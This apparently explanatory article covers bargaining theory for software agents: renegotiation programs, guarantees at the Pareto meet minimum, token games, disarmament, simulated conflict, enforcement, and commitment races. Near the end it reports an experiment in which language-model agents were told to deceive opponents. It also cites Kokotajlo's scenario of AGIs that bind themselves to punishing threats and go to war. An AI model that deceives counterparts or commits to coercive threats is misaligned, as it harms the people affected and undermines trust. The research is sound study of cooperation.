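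The PMM is usually inefficient because the players' lowest payoffs come from different outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues single it out because it is the most efficient point from which each player could move to its favourite outcome without making the other worse off. Aliceland could move from (0, 0) to (100, 0) without lowering Bobbesia's payoff. Moving there from (10, 10) would lower Bobbesia's payoff by 10, giving Bobbesia a reason to resist.

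*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues informally for this minimum. Suppose each country proposes something to replace war as the disagreement outcome, the replacement takes effect only if both propose the same one, and both bargain exactly as they would have without it. If they reach a deal, the replacement makes no difference, and if they fail, (0, 0) is better for both than war. A replacement worse than (0, 0) for both would waste something without giving either country an advantage, so it would be odd for either to expect the other to propose one.

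### Extending a renegotiation set

The formal version has to work for players who have not agreed on a replacement and who may already be willing to accept other outcomes. It uses the Pareto meet projection (PMP). Player *i*'s PMP of an outcome *a* contains every outcome *b* that meets two conditions:

- *u*ᵢ(*b*) ≥ max{PMMᵢ, *u*ᵢ(*a*)}. Player *i* gets at least its PMM payoff and at least what it got from *a*.
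- *u*ⱼ(*b*) = max{PMMⱼ, *u*ⱼ(*a*)}. The other player is raised to its PMM payoff if *a* gave it less, and otherwise gets the same as before.

Here are the two countries' projections of three possible outcomes, with Aliceland's payoff first:

| Outcome | Aliceland's PMP | Bobbesia's PMP | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50, −50 | From (0, 0) to (100, 0) | From (0, 0) to (0, 100) | 0, 0 |
| 20, −20 | From (20, 0) to (100, 0) | From (20, 0) to (20, 80) | 20, 0 |
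| 30, 40 | From (30, 40) to (60, 40) | From (30, 40) to (30, 70) | 30, 40 |

In every row, Aliceland's projection contains improvements for Aliceland that help Bobbesia as little as possible, and vice versa for Bobbesia's. The two projections share exactly one outcome. If either country was below its PMM payoff, the shared outcome raises it to that level.

A program's PMP-extension is the same program with these outcomes added to its renegotiation set. Against each opponent, the extended program first computes the outcome the original would have reached. It then adds the player's PMP of that outcome to the set the original would have returned.

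With the sets {(70, 30)} and {(40, 60)}, the original outcome is war. Aliceland adds everything from (0, 0) to (100, 0), and Bobbesia adds everything from (0, 0) to (0, 100). The sets now overlap at (0, 0), and each country gains 50 compared with war, though they still don't agree on how to divide the territory.

The extension can also improve an agreement that the players would have reached without it. In the previous section's Scheduling Game example, the first person and a lenient second person settled on a gamble worth (2, 2/3), with a one-in-three chance of no meeting. The first person's PMP of this gamble contains the outcomes that give the second person 1 and the first at least 2. One of them is a coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 3, worth (2, 1), which the lenient second person also accepts. The extension therefore removes the risk of a missed meeting without lowering the first person's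 payoff.

To get the guarantee, each player would only need to add the outcome in its PMP that it likes least, such as (0, 0) in place of war. DiGiovanni and colleagues add the whole PMP because a player who accepts (0, 0) would presumably also accept outcomes that are better for itself and no better for the other side.

### What Theorem 3 says

Theorem 3 is the main result of DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper. It applies to games with complete information in which players choose their programs independently, and it makes four further assumptions:

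- *The selection function is transitive.* If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the function's old choice, its new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
- *The players' actions vary continuously.* This ensures that the outcomes the extension needs are available, and lotteries can provide the continuity. If Slot 3 did not exist and the two people could not use lotteries, the first person's PMP of a missed meeting would contain only Slot 1 and the second's only Slot 2, so the extended sets might not overlap.
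- *The players are certain that set-valued renegotiation won't be punished.* This is Assumption 8(i), which adapts the earlier no-punishment assumption to programs that propose sets.
- *The players are certain that the PMP-extension won't be punished.* This is Assumption 8(ii).

To state Assumption 8(ii), let *RN*₁ be player 1's original renegotiation function and *RN*₁⁺ the extended one. For every renegotiation function *RN*₂ that player 1 thinks player 2 might use, and every default outcome *a*, the assumption requires that

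*RN*₂(*RN*₁⁺, *a*) = *RN*₂(*RN*₁, *a*) ∪ *V*

where *V* contains only outcomes from player 1's PMP, and may be empty. In other words, player 2 still accepts everything it would have accepted from the original program. It may also accept some of the outcomes that player 1 has added, but it makes no other change.

If some player gets less than its PMM payoff in a subjective equilibrium, every player's program can be replaced with its PMP-extension. According to the theorem, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its PMM payoff.

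The proof first shows that player 1 does at least as well with the extension against each program that player 2 might submit. Assumption 8(i) allows it to treat a program without a clause as one whose renegotiation set is always empty. There are then three cases:

1. *Player 2 accepts none of the added outcomes.* The agreement set stays the same, and so does player 1's payoff.
2. *Player 2 accepts some of them, and the players would otherwise have failed to agree.* The agreement set now consists entirely of added outcomes, and each is at least as good for both players as the default outcome.
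3. *Player 2 accepts some of them, and the players would have agreed anyway.* Each added outcome is at least as good for both players as the original agreement. Because the selection function is transitive, the new agreement is too.

The same reasoning applies to player 2. When both players extend their sets, both sets contain the outcome where the two projections cross, and that outcome gives each player at least its PMM payoff. By Proposition 4, each player also gets at least as much as it would have got from the defaults alone. With more than two players, each player's projection fixes every other player's payoff at its PMM level, or at what that player already had if that was more.

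As with Proposition 2, the preference for the extension is only weak, so DiGiovanni and colleagues again add a tie-breaking rule. A player who expects the same payoff either way chooses the larger set.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also use this rule to answer an objection they raise themselves. Aliceland could add only its favourite outcome, (100, 0), and the same proof would show that it loses nothing by doing so. But if both countries did this, the sets would not overlap. The reply is that a country that has added its favourite still loses nothing by adding the rest of its PMP, and the rule requires it to do so.

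### Why the players need not offer more

The same rule doesn't lead the countries to accept an even split as well, because adding the even split to a country's set can reduce that country's payoff. Suppose Aliceland's set contains the even split, (50, 50), along with its PMP of war. Without the even split, every outcome in the set would give Bobbesia 0, so Bobbesia would lose nothing by accepting (100, 0). With it, Bobbesia can get 50 by refusing everything that gives it less, and Aliceland then gets 50 when it might have had 100.

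Whether Aliceland should take this risk depends on what it expects from Bobbesia. Suppose Aliceland is 95% sure that Bobbesia will accept (100, 0) as a fallback, and expects (0, 0) otherwise. Aliceland's expected payoff from refusing to give Bobbesia anything is then 95. Bobbesia might accept (100, 0) because it expects its own demands to succeed, and thinks they would fail only if Aliceland refused to settle for less than 100. But if Bobbesia reasons the same way about Aliceland, both refuse to give anything and they get (0, 0).

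DiGiovanni and colleagues also consider whether the countries could do better by renegotiating several times, with each round starting from the outcome of the last and having to improve on it. Proposition 5 shows that this doesn't raise the guarantee. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, there are beliefs under which every round is an improvement but the players still finish within that margin of the PMM. The result covers games that are not zero-sum, have continuous payoffs that include everything from the PMM up to the efficient outcomes, and have no outcome that gives two players their best payoffs at once.

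For example, suppose there are five rounds. Aliceland believes that Bobbesia will accept outcomes increasingly favourable to Aliceland, and that by the last round it will almost certainly accept any outcome that gives Aliceland up to 99. Aliceland can then offer Bobbesia 1 in that round at almost no risk, because (99, 1) uses up the whole territory. If it offered 10, the agreement set would contain every division from (99, 1) to (90, 10), and the selection function might pick (90, 10). Aliceland therefore offers 0.2 in the first round and raises its offer by 0.2 each round. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, the outcome rises from (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 1), and the countries waste 98 of the 100 units.

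These beliefs are compatible with Theorem 3, since each country expects the other to follow a fixed schedule that its own actions don't affect. But Proposition 5 doesn't imply that players will usually end up near the PMM. Countries with more generous sets can do much better, as in the agreement on (50, 20) in the previous section. The PMM is only the most that the theorem guarantees without further information about the players' beliefs.

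### Finnveden's objection

DiGiovanni and colleagues defend Assumption 8(ii) by arguing that Bobbesia has nothing to gain from punishing the extension. If Bobbesia's set stays fixed, the outcomes Aliceland adds can't lead to an agreement better for Bobbesia and worse for Aliceland than the original one. Bobbesia also can't profit by causing a failure on purpose, because a failure gives it 0, which it could have had by surrendering.

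Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this overlooks how Bobbesia chooses its set. DiGiovanni explains that the extension offers the PMM to any opponent that uses set-valued renegotiation, even one that has become more aggressive. Such an opponent has little to lose by holding out for more.

Suppose the countries' defaults clash and Bobbesia is deciding which fallbacks to accept. Aliceland will settle for an even split. There is also a 70% chance that it will give way to (25, 75), but only if Bobbesia refuses any deal that gives it less than 75. Bobbesia's expected payoffs are:

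| Bobbesia's choice | Failure means war | Failure means the PMM |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hold out for 75 | 37.5 | 52.5 |

If failure means war, holding out is worth 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 50 = 37.5 to Bobbesia, so it accepts the even split, which gives it 50. If Aliceland has extended its set, Bobbesia can hold out for 75 and also accept (0, 0) if that fails. Holding out is then worth 0.7 × 75 = 52.5, which is more than 50, so Bobbesia holds out. The extension therefore lowers Aliceland's expected payoff from 50 to 0.7 × 25 = 17.5.

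The extension changes Bobbesia's choice only if Bobbesia thinks the probability of success is between about 67% and 80%. Bobbesia prefers to hold out above 80% when failure means war, but above about 67% when failure means the PMM. Aliceland doesn't know what Bobbesia believes, and Theorem 3 requires Aliceland to be certain that the extension won't lead Bobbesia to switch to holding out.

The theorem remains valid, because a Bobbesia that drops the even split from its set violates Assumption 8(ii), but the objection weakens the case for believing that assumption. The same incentive can lead an agent to raise its original demands when it expects a fallback, but here it affects what the agent accepts during renegotiation. Bobbesia doesn't have to guess whether Aliceland has a fallback to offer, since its function reads Aliceland's function. The conditional sets that make the guarantee possible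 also let an opponent respond to the extension.

### Making the offer conditional

The proposed repair is for Aliceland to add its PMP only if Bobbesia doesn't become more aggressive in response. Aliceland's program would compare what Bobbesia accepts from the extended program with what Bobbesia would have accepted from the original. If Bobbesia has dropped the even split because of the extension, Aliceland withdraws the offer of (0, 0).

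In the example, failure then means war if Bobbesia holds out because of the extension. Holding out is again worth 37.5 to Bobbesia, so it accepts 50 and Aliceland keeps its 50.

Aliceland doesn't withdraw the offer from an opponent that would have held out anyway. If Bobbesia thought the chance of success was 85%, it would hold out even at the risk of war, for an expected payoff of 0.85 × 75 − 0.15 × 50 = 56.25. Because it isn't holding out in response to the extension, it can still fall back to (0, 0). The fallback raises Bobbesia's expected payoff to 63.75 and Aliceland's from 13.75 to 21.25.

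Bobbesia can still become more aggressive and qualify by holding out against everyone. Suppose it expects a share *m* of the programs it might face to have the conditional extension. If it holds out against every program, it gets 52.5 from those with the extension and 37.5 from the rest, an average of 37.5 + 15*m*, which is more than 50 when *m* is above five sixths. Bobbesia's two responses are identical, so no program that compares them withdraws the offer. The repair removes the incentive to treat extended programs worse than others, but bargaining could still become more aggressive in general if the extension became common.

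The repair also needs an assumption about how opponents that forfeit the offer will bargain. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* states one for its informal version of the argument. Aliceland must believe that if Bobbesia forfeits the offer by bargaining differently because of it, Bobbesia will bargain as it would have without the offer. Bobbesia might not do this if it judges by coarse signs. For example, if it takes the extension as a sign of weakness and raises its estimate that holding out will succeed from 70% to 85%, it prefers to hold out even though failure means war.

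A formal version would also have to avoid circular calculations. Aliceland's set would depend on how Bobbesia's function responds to Aliceland's function, and that response might depend on the set that Aliceland's function returns. The original extension doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how the program would have done without the extension.

As of 2026, the repair is a proposal without a published proof. DiGiovanni writes in the 2026 research agenda that Algorithm 2 should be reworked. According to the agenda, making the offer conditional appears straightforward, but researchers still need to confirm that it makes sense formally. One of the authors has also called the repair promising but said they were not very confident that it works. In July 2026, Macé and colleagues changed their description of the required assumptions about beliefs from "mild" to "arguably strong".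 The authors hope to publish a corrected paper, but in August 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's page for the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues still had the 2025 version, with no mention of a revision.

### Earlier work on the same minimum

Rabin studied the PMM in the 1990s in games with cheap talk, where players can exchange messages before they act, and the messages neither bind them nor directly affect their payoffs. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Rabin proved that players in a bargaining problem get at least their PMM payoffs if each knows the other's strategy exactly, apart from any randomisation, but that this guarantee fails if their beliefs about each other can be wrong. Vasco Santos obtained similar results in 2000 for players who take turns making announcements, rather than announcing simultaneously as Rabin's players do.

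Subjective equilibrium allows players to be wrong about each other, so it is closer to the case in which Rabin's guarantee fails. DiGiovanni and colleagues recover the guarantee by using binding programs instead of talk and assuming that players expect no punishment. Finnveden's objection matters because, without a believable version of that assumption, nothing in their argument replaces the accurate knowledge that Rabin's players have.

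In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a bargaining procedure for agents with different ideas of what is fair. According to Macé and colleagues, the procedure guarantees the PMM if all the agents use it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each agent would choose to. DiGiovanni, crediting Yudkowsky, explains that the PMM is a natural limit because an agent that accepts only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than total surrender does not reward the other side for refusing to deal. Finnveden's example shows that this restriction is not enough, because such a fallback can still reduce what an agent risks by demanding more.

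In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor followed up a suggestion of Yudkowsky's with a cooperative bargaining solution, a rule for choosing one of the available agreements. Such rules usually measure each party's gain relative to the disagreement outcome, but Diffractor's measures it relative to the PMM.

If a rule gives both countries equal gains, the outcome depends on the starting point. In the previous section's war, which Aliceland would win 80% of the time, fighting is worth (−20, −80). Equal gains over war lead to (80, 20), while equal gains over the PMM lead to (50, 50). Starting from the PMM removes Aliceland's advantage from military strength, so Aliceland has a reason to prefer another rule. Macé and colleagues note that Diffractor doesn't address how the parties would coordinate on using the solution. Theorem 3 is less ambitious, since it leaves the parties to bargain over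 everything above the PMM.

### How much protection the minimum gives

DiGiovanni says the result leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. This holds for the most extreme demands possible, but not always for the demands the others actually made. For example, if each country demands 60 and they fall back to the PMM, each gets 0, but conceding to the other's demand would have given it 40.

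The PMM is most valuable when failure is much worse than surrender. In the Costly War game, each country loses 100 by fighting instead of dividing the territory evenly, and the PMM recovers half of that loss. If war were worth −10,000 to each country, the PMM would recover 10,000 of the 10,050 each would lose. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which the guarantee rules out if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

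The guarantee is worth little if surrender is nearly as bad as fighting, and nothing if surrender is worse. In the milder war from an earlier section, fighting is worth 30 to each country when the odds are even. The PMM is still (0, 0), so both countries would rather fight than accept it. An agreement could make both better off, but Theorem 3 doesn't ensure that they reach one.

Sometimes the guarantee protects only one side. Suppose that in the Costly War game Bobbesia could take the whole territory and also subjugate Aliceland, with payoffs of (−80, 120). This outcome is efficient, so the PMM becomes (−80, 0) even if Bobbesia never demands that outcome. Aliceland prefers war, which gives it −50, to its PMM payoff of −80. If both countries extend their sets and those sets have nothing else in common, the fallback is (−50, 0). Bobbesia gains 50 compared with war, and Aliceland gains nothing.

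Against an opponent like this, Aliceland would add its PMP only because of the tie-breaking rule, and even a slight risk would be a reason to leave it out. If Aliceland made the offer unconditionally, the Bobbesia in Finnveden's example would again prefer to hold out for 75, since it would lose nothing from failure. Aliceland's expected payoff would be 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 50 = 2.5, compared with 50 without the offer.

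The same could happen in DiGiovanni's example of two AI systems that bargain over a successor's values. If system A considers a successor with only B's values as bad as doomsday, A's PMM payoff is no better than doomsday, so the guarantee gives A no protection. It may still protect B if B prefers a successor with only A's values to doomsday.

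## Fallbacks that work without reading the other side's code

Renegotiation programs depend on each side being able to check what the other would have done in situations that never arise. DiGiovanni calls this requirement "verifiable logical counterfactuals". Algorithm 1 needs this information to run the two defaults against each other, and the repaired offer of the minimum payoff requires it for checking whether the other side has become more aggressive.

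Anyone who can read a program's text can answer such questions, since the text specifies a response to every possible opponent. Few negotiators can be read this way. A government's plans are partly in its ministers' heads, and an AI developer may let outsiders query a model without showing them its inner workings. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, represent such cases by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the programs cooperate more when they can learn more about each other. Several other schemes try to replace damaging clashes while revealing less.

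### Token games

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study promises that an outsider can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. For example, the parties can promise to settle a dispute by a token game. They first agree on a list that assigns a real outcome, or a lottery over real outcomes, to each combination of token moves. Then each party announces a move. The announcements have no effect by themselves, but the parties have promised to carry out whatever is listed for the moves they announced.

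In the Seaway Dispute example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's territory and the rest is unclaimed. Each country chooses whether to claim the whole passage or only the unclaimed part, and whether to send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If only one country claims the whole passage, it faces international outrage and gets a payoff of −10. Each country therefore does better to claim only the unclaimed part, whatever the other does. The choice between navy and announcement is then a game of Chicken, in which a navy beats an announcement and two navies fight.

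The countries have a better option that they would not reach on their own. If both claim the whole passage, one by navy and the other by announcement, the country with the navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. The total of 7 is higher than the 5 available from the unclaimed part, because control of a longer stretch is worth disproportionately more. The token game uses this extra value:

| Moves of the first and second country | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries do after the token moves |
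|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share the unclaimed part (20%), or one of them takes the whole passage (40% each) |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | The first takes the whole passage (two thirds) or the second does (one third) |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same lottery with the countries swapped |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Toss a coin between sharing the unclaimed part and fighting over it |

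If each country expects to get 5 because the other will back down, no single outcome can satisfy both, since none gives both more than 3.5. But both can accept the token game, because each of its results is at least as good for both countries as the corresponding result in the original game.

This argument assumes that the countries would make the same moves in both games. Each token payoff is 0.6*v* + 2, where *v* is the original payoff, so the rescaling leaves the decision unchanged. In either game, a country does best to choose the navy if it thinks the other will announce with a probability above 10/13, or about 77%. (The 2025 preprint of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives −5.5 for the clash, which doesn't fit the formula. The published version has −4.)

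The rescaling is also why the countries must still fight half the time after a clash. Suppose they kept the original payoffs but replaced the clash with peaceful sharing, worth 2 to each. A country that chose the navy would then get 5 instead of 2 if the other chose an announcement, and 2 instead of 0 if the other also chose the navy. Both would choose the navy, and a country that would have got 5 in the original game would get 2. A token game avoids this moral hazard problem by keeping a clash bad enough, relative to the other results, that nobody wants to take more risks.

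A clash in the Seaway Dispute can be worth at most −4 under any such rescaling. The payoff of 5 must not fall, and the countries can share at most 7, so the payoff of 0 can rise to at most 2. A formula that turns 0 into 2 and leaves 5 unchanged has to multiply each payoff by 0.6 and add 2.

For many bargaining problems, no token game of this kind exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a rescaling can't help two players if default play could lead to two or more different payoff profiles that are already efficient. For example, if each country in the Costly War game might demand 40 or 60, then (60, 40) and (40, 60) are both efficient, so the token game has to leave Aliceland's payoffs of 60 and 40 unchanged. The only formula of the form *mv* + *b* that leaves two different numbers unchanged is *v* itself, so war stays at −50. The same problem arises in the Scheduling Game, where (3, 1)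 and (1, 3) are both efficient. The Seaway Dispute is unusual in that even its successful deals leave something to gain.

The practical requirements are modest by comparison. The countries must choose their token moves before seeing each other's, which they can do by writing them on paper and turning the papers over together. They also need a lottery that neither can rig. For example, each could submit a string of bits, with a fixed rule for combining them so that the result is random if either string is. The countries have to believe that people play two games of the same shape in the same way, but nobody has to verify how either country would have played the original game.

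### Giving up an option

The parties can also promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob each make a low, medium or high demand when negotiating a contract. Alice, a lawyer, can put loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the harm from loopholes but makes the deal less flexible. Loopholes always benefit Alice, so Bob expects them and insists on a simple contract.

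Suppose Alice promises their whole social circle not to use loopholes, and would lose more by breaking the promise than the loopholes are worth. Bob then has no reason to insist on a simple contract. If Bob accepts the flexible one, both get 1 more from every combination of demands. A negotiation that would have failed still fails, but leaves each with 2 instead of 1. With the paper's payoffs, however, Bob does equally well with either contract once Alice has given up loopholes. If Bob kept the simple one, Alice would be 1 worse off than before the promise.

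Anyone who reads a disarmament contract can easily see whether it has loopholes. Finding a suitable disarmament is harder. Deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

### Revealing the default

If the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done, they can promise to act on that information. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this default remapping. Its results depend on how many parties take part.

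If everyone takes part, the parties agree on a function that maps each default outcome to the outcome they will carry out. A safe Pareto improvement of this kind exists whenever default play could end in an outcome that some available alternative improves on, because the parties can replace that outcome and leave the rest unchanged. This condition holds in the Costly War game and the Scheduling Game, where token games fail, and a computer can check it quickly.

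A joint remapping works much like a pair of matching renegotiation clauses, since both apply a shared function to the default outcome. Like Proposition 1, the existence result does not establish whether each party would want to take part or which function they would agree on.

One party can also remap its own default without the other's cooperation, whereas a renegotiation clause does nothing unless the other side has one too. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two players who each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The first player's robot can steal from a shared resource, and the second player's robot can guard it. By default, the first robot steals and the second guards. Suppose the first player commits its robot to the project it would have chosen anyway, but without stealing. Guarding then only slows the work, so the second player's robot stops guarding. The payoffs rise from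 (4, 2) to (5, 3) if both robots choose project 1, and from (2, 4) to (3, 5) if both choose project 2. The second player gains exactly 1 whichever projects the robots choose, so it has no reason to change its choice of project.

Such opportunities are hard to find. The first player controls only one side of the game, so it has to look for another part of the game where the second player's payoffs have the same pattern as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even with two players.

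Both versions require a default that the party can reveal but can't adjust. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of someone who everyone knows plans to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If a party can choose which default to report after the function is in place, the report becomes a move in a token game. In the Seaway Dispute, both countries would report that they had planned to send the navy if they knew that a clash would lead to peaceful sharing.

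### Delegates who still fear the clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having delegates choose the moves. In their example of two countries disputing a desert, each country's delegate either demands the land or holds back. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both demand it, the countries would normally go to war. Under the scheme, they agree beforehand that if both delegates demand the land, both countries will hold back, and each will get 1. They still pay their delegates as if the demands had led to war, as in the earlier scheme in which neither country raises a military.

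The delegates therefore stay cautious, and the countries can avoid all the losses from war instead of only some. In principle, this works whenever default play could lead to an inefficient outcome, if the delegates bargain over the token moves as they would have over the real ones.

Each country has to trust that the other's delegate cares about the assigned payoffs. That may be reasonable if the delegate is a hired negotiator with a public contract, but it is less so if the delegate is a minister who would be glad to see the war avoided and whose instructions are private. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think the necessary transparency is out of reach when the decision is made in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome. For AI systems, DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal could remove the need to verify counterfactuals, since others might only have to confirm that the developer had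 changed the system's goals.

The scheme also adds coordination between the delegates, who now choose token moves, see the result and then carry out a joint plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this coordination must not change what the original outcomes are worth. It could in Chicken, where a driver earns admiration by accepting a grave risk. If everyone knows that a coin toss will replace the crash, the driver may no longer earn that admiration.

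### Honouring a simulated war

Simulated conflict settles a failed negotiation by a simulated war, and neither party needs to know beforehand what the other would have demanded. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup as precedents. In counting coup, Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by feats such as touching an enemy in battle and getting away.

The simulation needs accurate information about both sides' forces and plans. A country could exaggerate its strength, and an honest account of its weaknesses would help the enemy if the scheme broke down. The parties could give their data to a neutral operator, but they would then have to trust the operator.

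The loser also has to accept the result. In the earlier, milder war, where the winner takes territory worth 100 and each country loses 20 by fighting, fighting with an even chance of winning is worth 30. A Bobbesia that loses a coin toss would therefore rather fight than hand over the territory and get 0. If a simulation correctly predicts the winner with probability *r*, fighting after losing the simulation is worth 100(1 − *r*) − 20, which is below 0 when *r* is above 0.8. An accurate simulation is therefore easier to enforce than a coin toss, because a country that loses the simulation would probably do badly in a real war.

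Even then, Bobbesia could refuse to leave and dare Aliceland to start a war that would harm them both. The countries would be back in the kind of standoff the simulation was meant to settle, so they still need a way to make the loser comply.

### Making the parties keep their promises

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that promises could be enforced by legal contracts or by the damage to a party's reputation if it breaks its word. They argue that a promise almost has to be checkable afterwards for any outside enforcement to work, since a court can't punish a breach it can't detect.

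The penalty must also exceed the most a country could gain by disobeying the lottery. In the Seaway Dispute, that gain is largest when the lottery tells one country to claim the whole passage by announcement and the other to claim it all by navy. The country told to use an announcement gets −1 if it obeys, but 10 if it claims only the unclaimed part and leaves the other to face the outrage, so the penalty must be above 11.

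The case is harder when both countries choose the navy and the coin toss requires them to fight. Each gets −10 if they obey, and both would rather share the unclaimed part and get 2, so neither has a reason to report the other for staying at home. But if they expect to call off the fight, a clash in the token game is worth 2 instead of −4, and choosing the navy is then at least as good as announcing, whatever the other country does. The employer and worker in Fudenberg and Tirole's model face the same difficulty, since both want to drop a wasteful term once it has served its purpose. The countries would need an enforcer that punishes them even when neither complains.

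Reputation can sometimes give a party a reason to join as well as to comply. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a party gains from being known to resist coercion, but also from being known to accept safe Pareto improvements on what would otherwise have happened.

Contracts can make each side's promise conditional on the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a contract that pays a delegate according to the substitute payoffs only if the other side has signed an analogous contract. A smart contract could do the same for software agents and let anyone inspect the terms. The parties could also sign a single contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed, so nobody risks being the only one bound.

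A conditional climate law would come close to a readable program. For example, a law could commit a country to cutting emissions by 30% if other countries pass matching laws and by 10% otherwise. Other governments could read in the law what the country would do in either case, and they could measure its emissions. But a later legislature could repeal the law, which a program game doesn't allow.

Experiments with language models give some evidence on which arrangements software agents can use. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which individual incentives work against cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged:

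| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments that depend on actions | 0.80 |

The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on the proposals. Contracts did far better than reputation, but the experimenters carried out every payment automatically. The result shows that the models could write and accept useful contracts, but it does not show whether anyone could enforce them. The games were also easier than the Costly War game in one respect, because the cooperative outcome was an obvious target for everyone.

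### Language models that read each other's strategies

If language models can predict how other agents' code will behave, full verification may become less of an obstacle. Early attempts to have programs analyse each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored the code and played randomly.

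In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models do better. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Negotiators would need to answer counterfactual questions of this kind. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic rather than relying on the names. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

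The test used 2025 models, and newer ones may be more accurate. But it included only one simple opponent, while the no-punishment assumption covers how a program responds to any clause it might meet. An agent that misread 12% of programs could still find a clause worthwhile on average, but it would lack the certainty the theorems require.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs that received the opponent's source code as input. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where that would help. Each pairing played ten series of ten rounds, and the agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing their own next one. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

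The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted by rewriting their programs between rounds, and only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. But agents in a single negotiation with a war at stake could not adapt this way.

Glass had players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. For one player at a time, a language model applies that player's strategy to the text of the other's and decides whether the player splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. Among nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those who would share in return, and the worst was to take everything from everyone. Two other models made the same decision as the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

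When two players each share only if the other would, sharing and taking are both consistent answers. The model's answer was sharing, but the strategies didn't require it. Conditional fallback offers can be circular in the same way, so parties who relied on such a judge would have to trust how it chooses between the consistent answers. Mistakes can also cause large losses. With Glass's payoffs, a player loses about five times as much by being refused a share as by giving one.

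Neither study included a renegotiation clause or a dispute in which the players want different efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni plans more relevant tests, such as whether models fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help, or refuse one because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni reports in the 2026 agenda that current models help with some conceptual tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

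## What the clause does and does not do about commitment races

In a program game, both parties submit their programs simultaneously, so neither can commit first. Outside the model, each party also chooses when to commit, and often gains by committing before the other. This can lead to a commitment race, in which both commit early and perhaps carelessly. A renegotiation clause reduces the damage if their commitments conflict, but it can also make racing more attractive.

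### Why committing first pays

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash.

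"First" refers to the order in which agents learn things, not to clock time. Suppose Aliceland binds itself on Monday and Bobbesia on Tuesday, but the news takes two days to travel. Neither knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, so neither has a reason to give way.

Thinking longer can therefore hurt. Suppose Bobbesia studies Aliceland and predicts that Aliceland will bind itself to demanding 60 of the 100 units. Bobbesia's best response is then to settle for 40. If Bobbesia had bound itself to demanding 60 before doing this research, and Aliceland had predicted this, Bobbesia would have got the 60. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take the pot just before the other does. Similarly, both agents would be better off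 if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

Kokotajlo gives an example of two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and go to war.

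The two rules can conflict. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have 100 units to divide, each gets 0 if they fail to agree, and Bobbesia has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each country 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Aliceland 66.7 and Bobbesia 33.3, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If Aliceland has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Bobbesia to the Nash solution, their claims add up to 116.7, and each regards the other as a bully.

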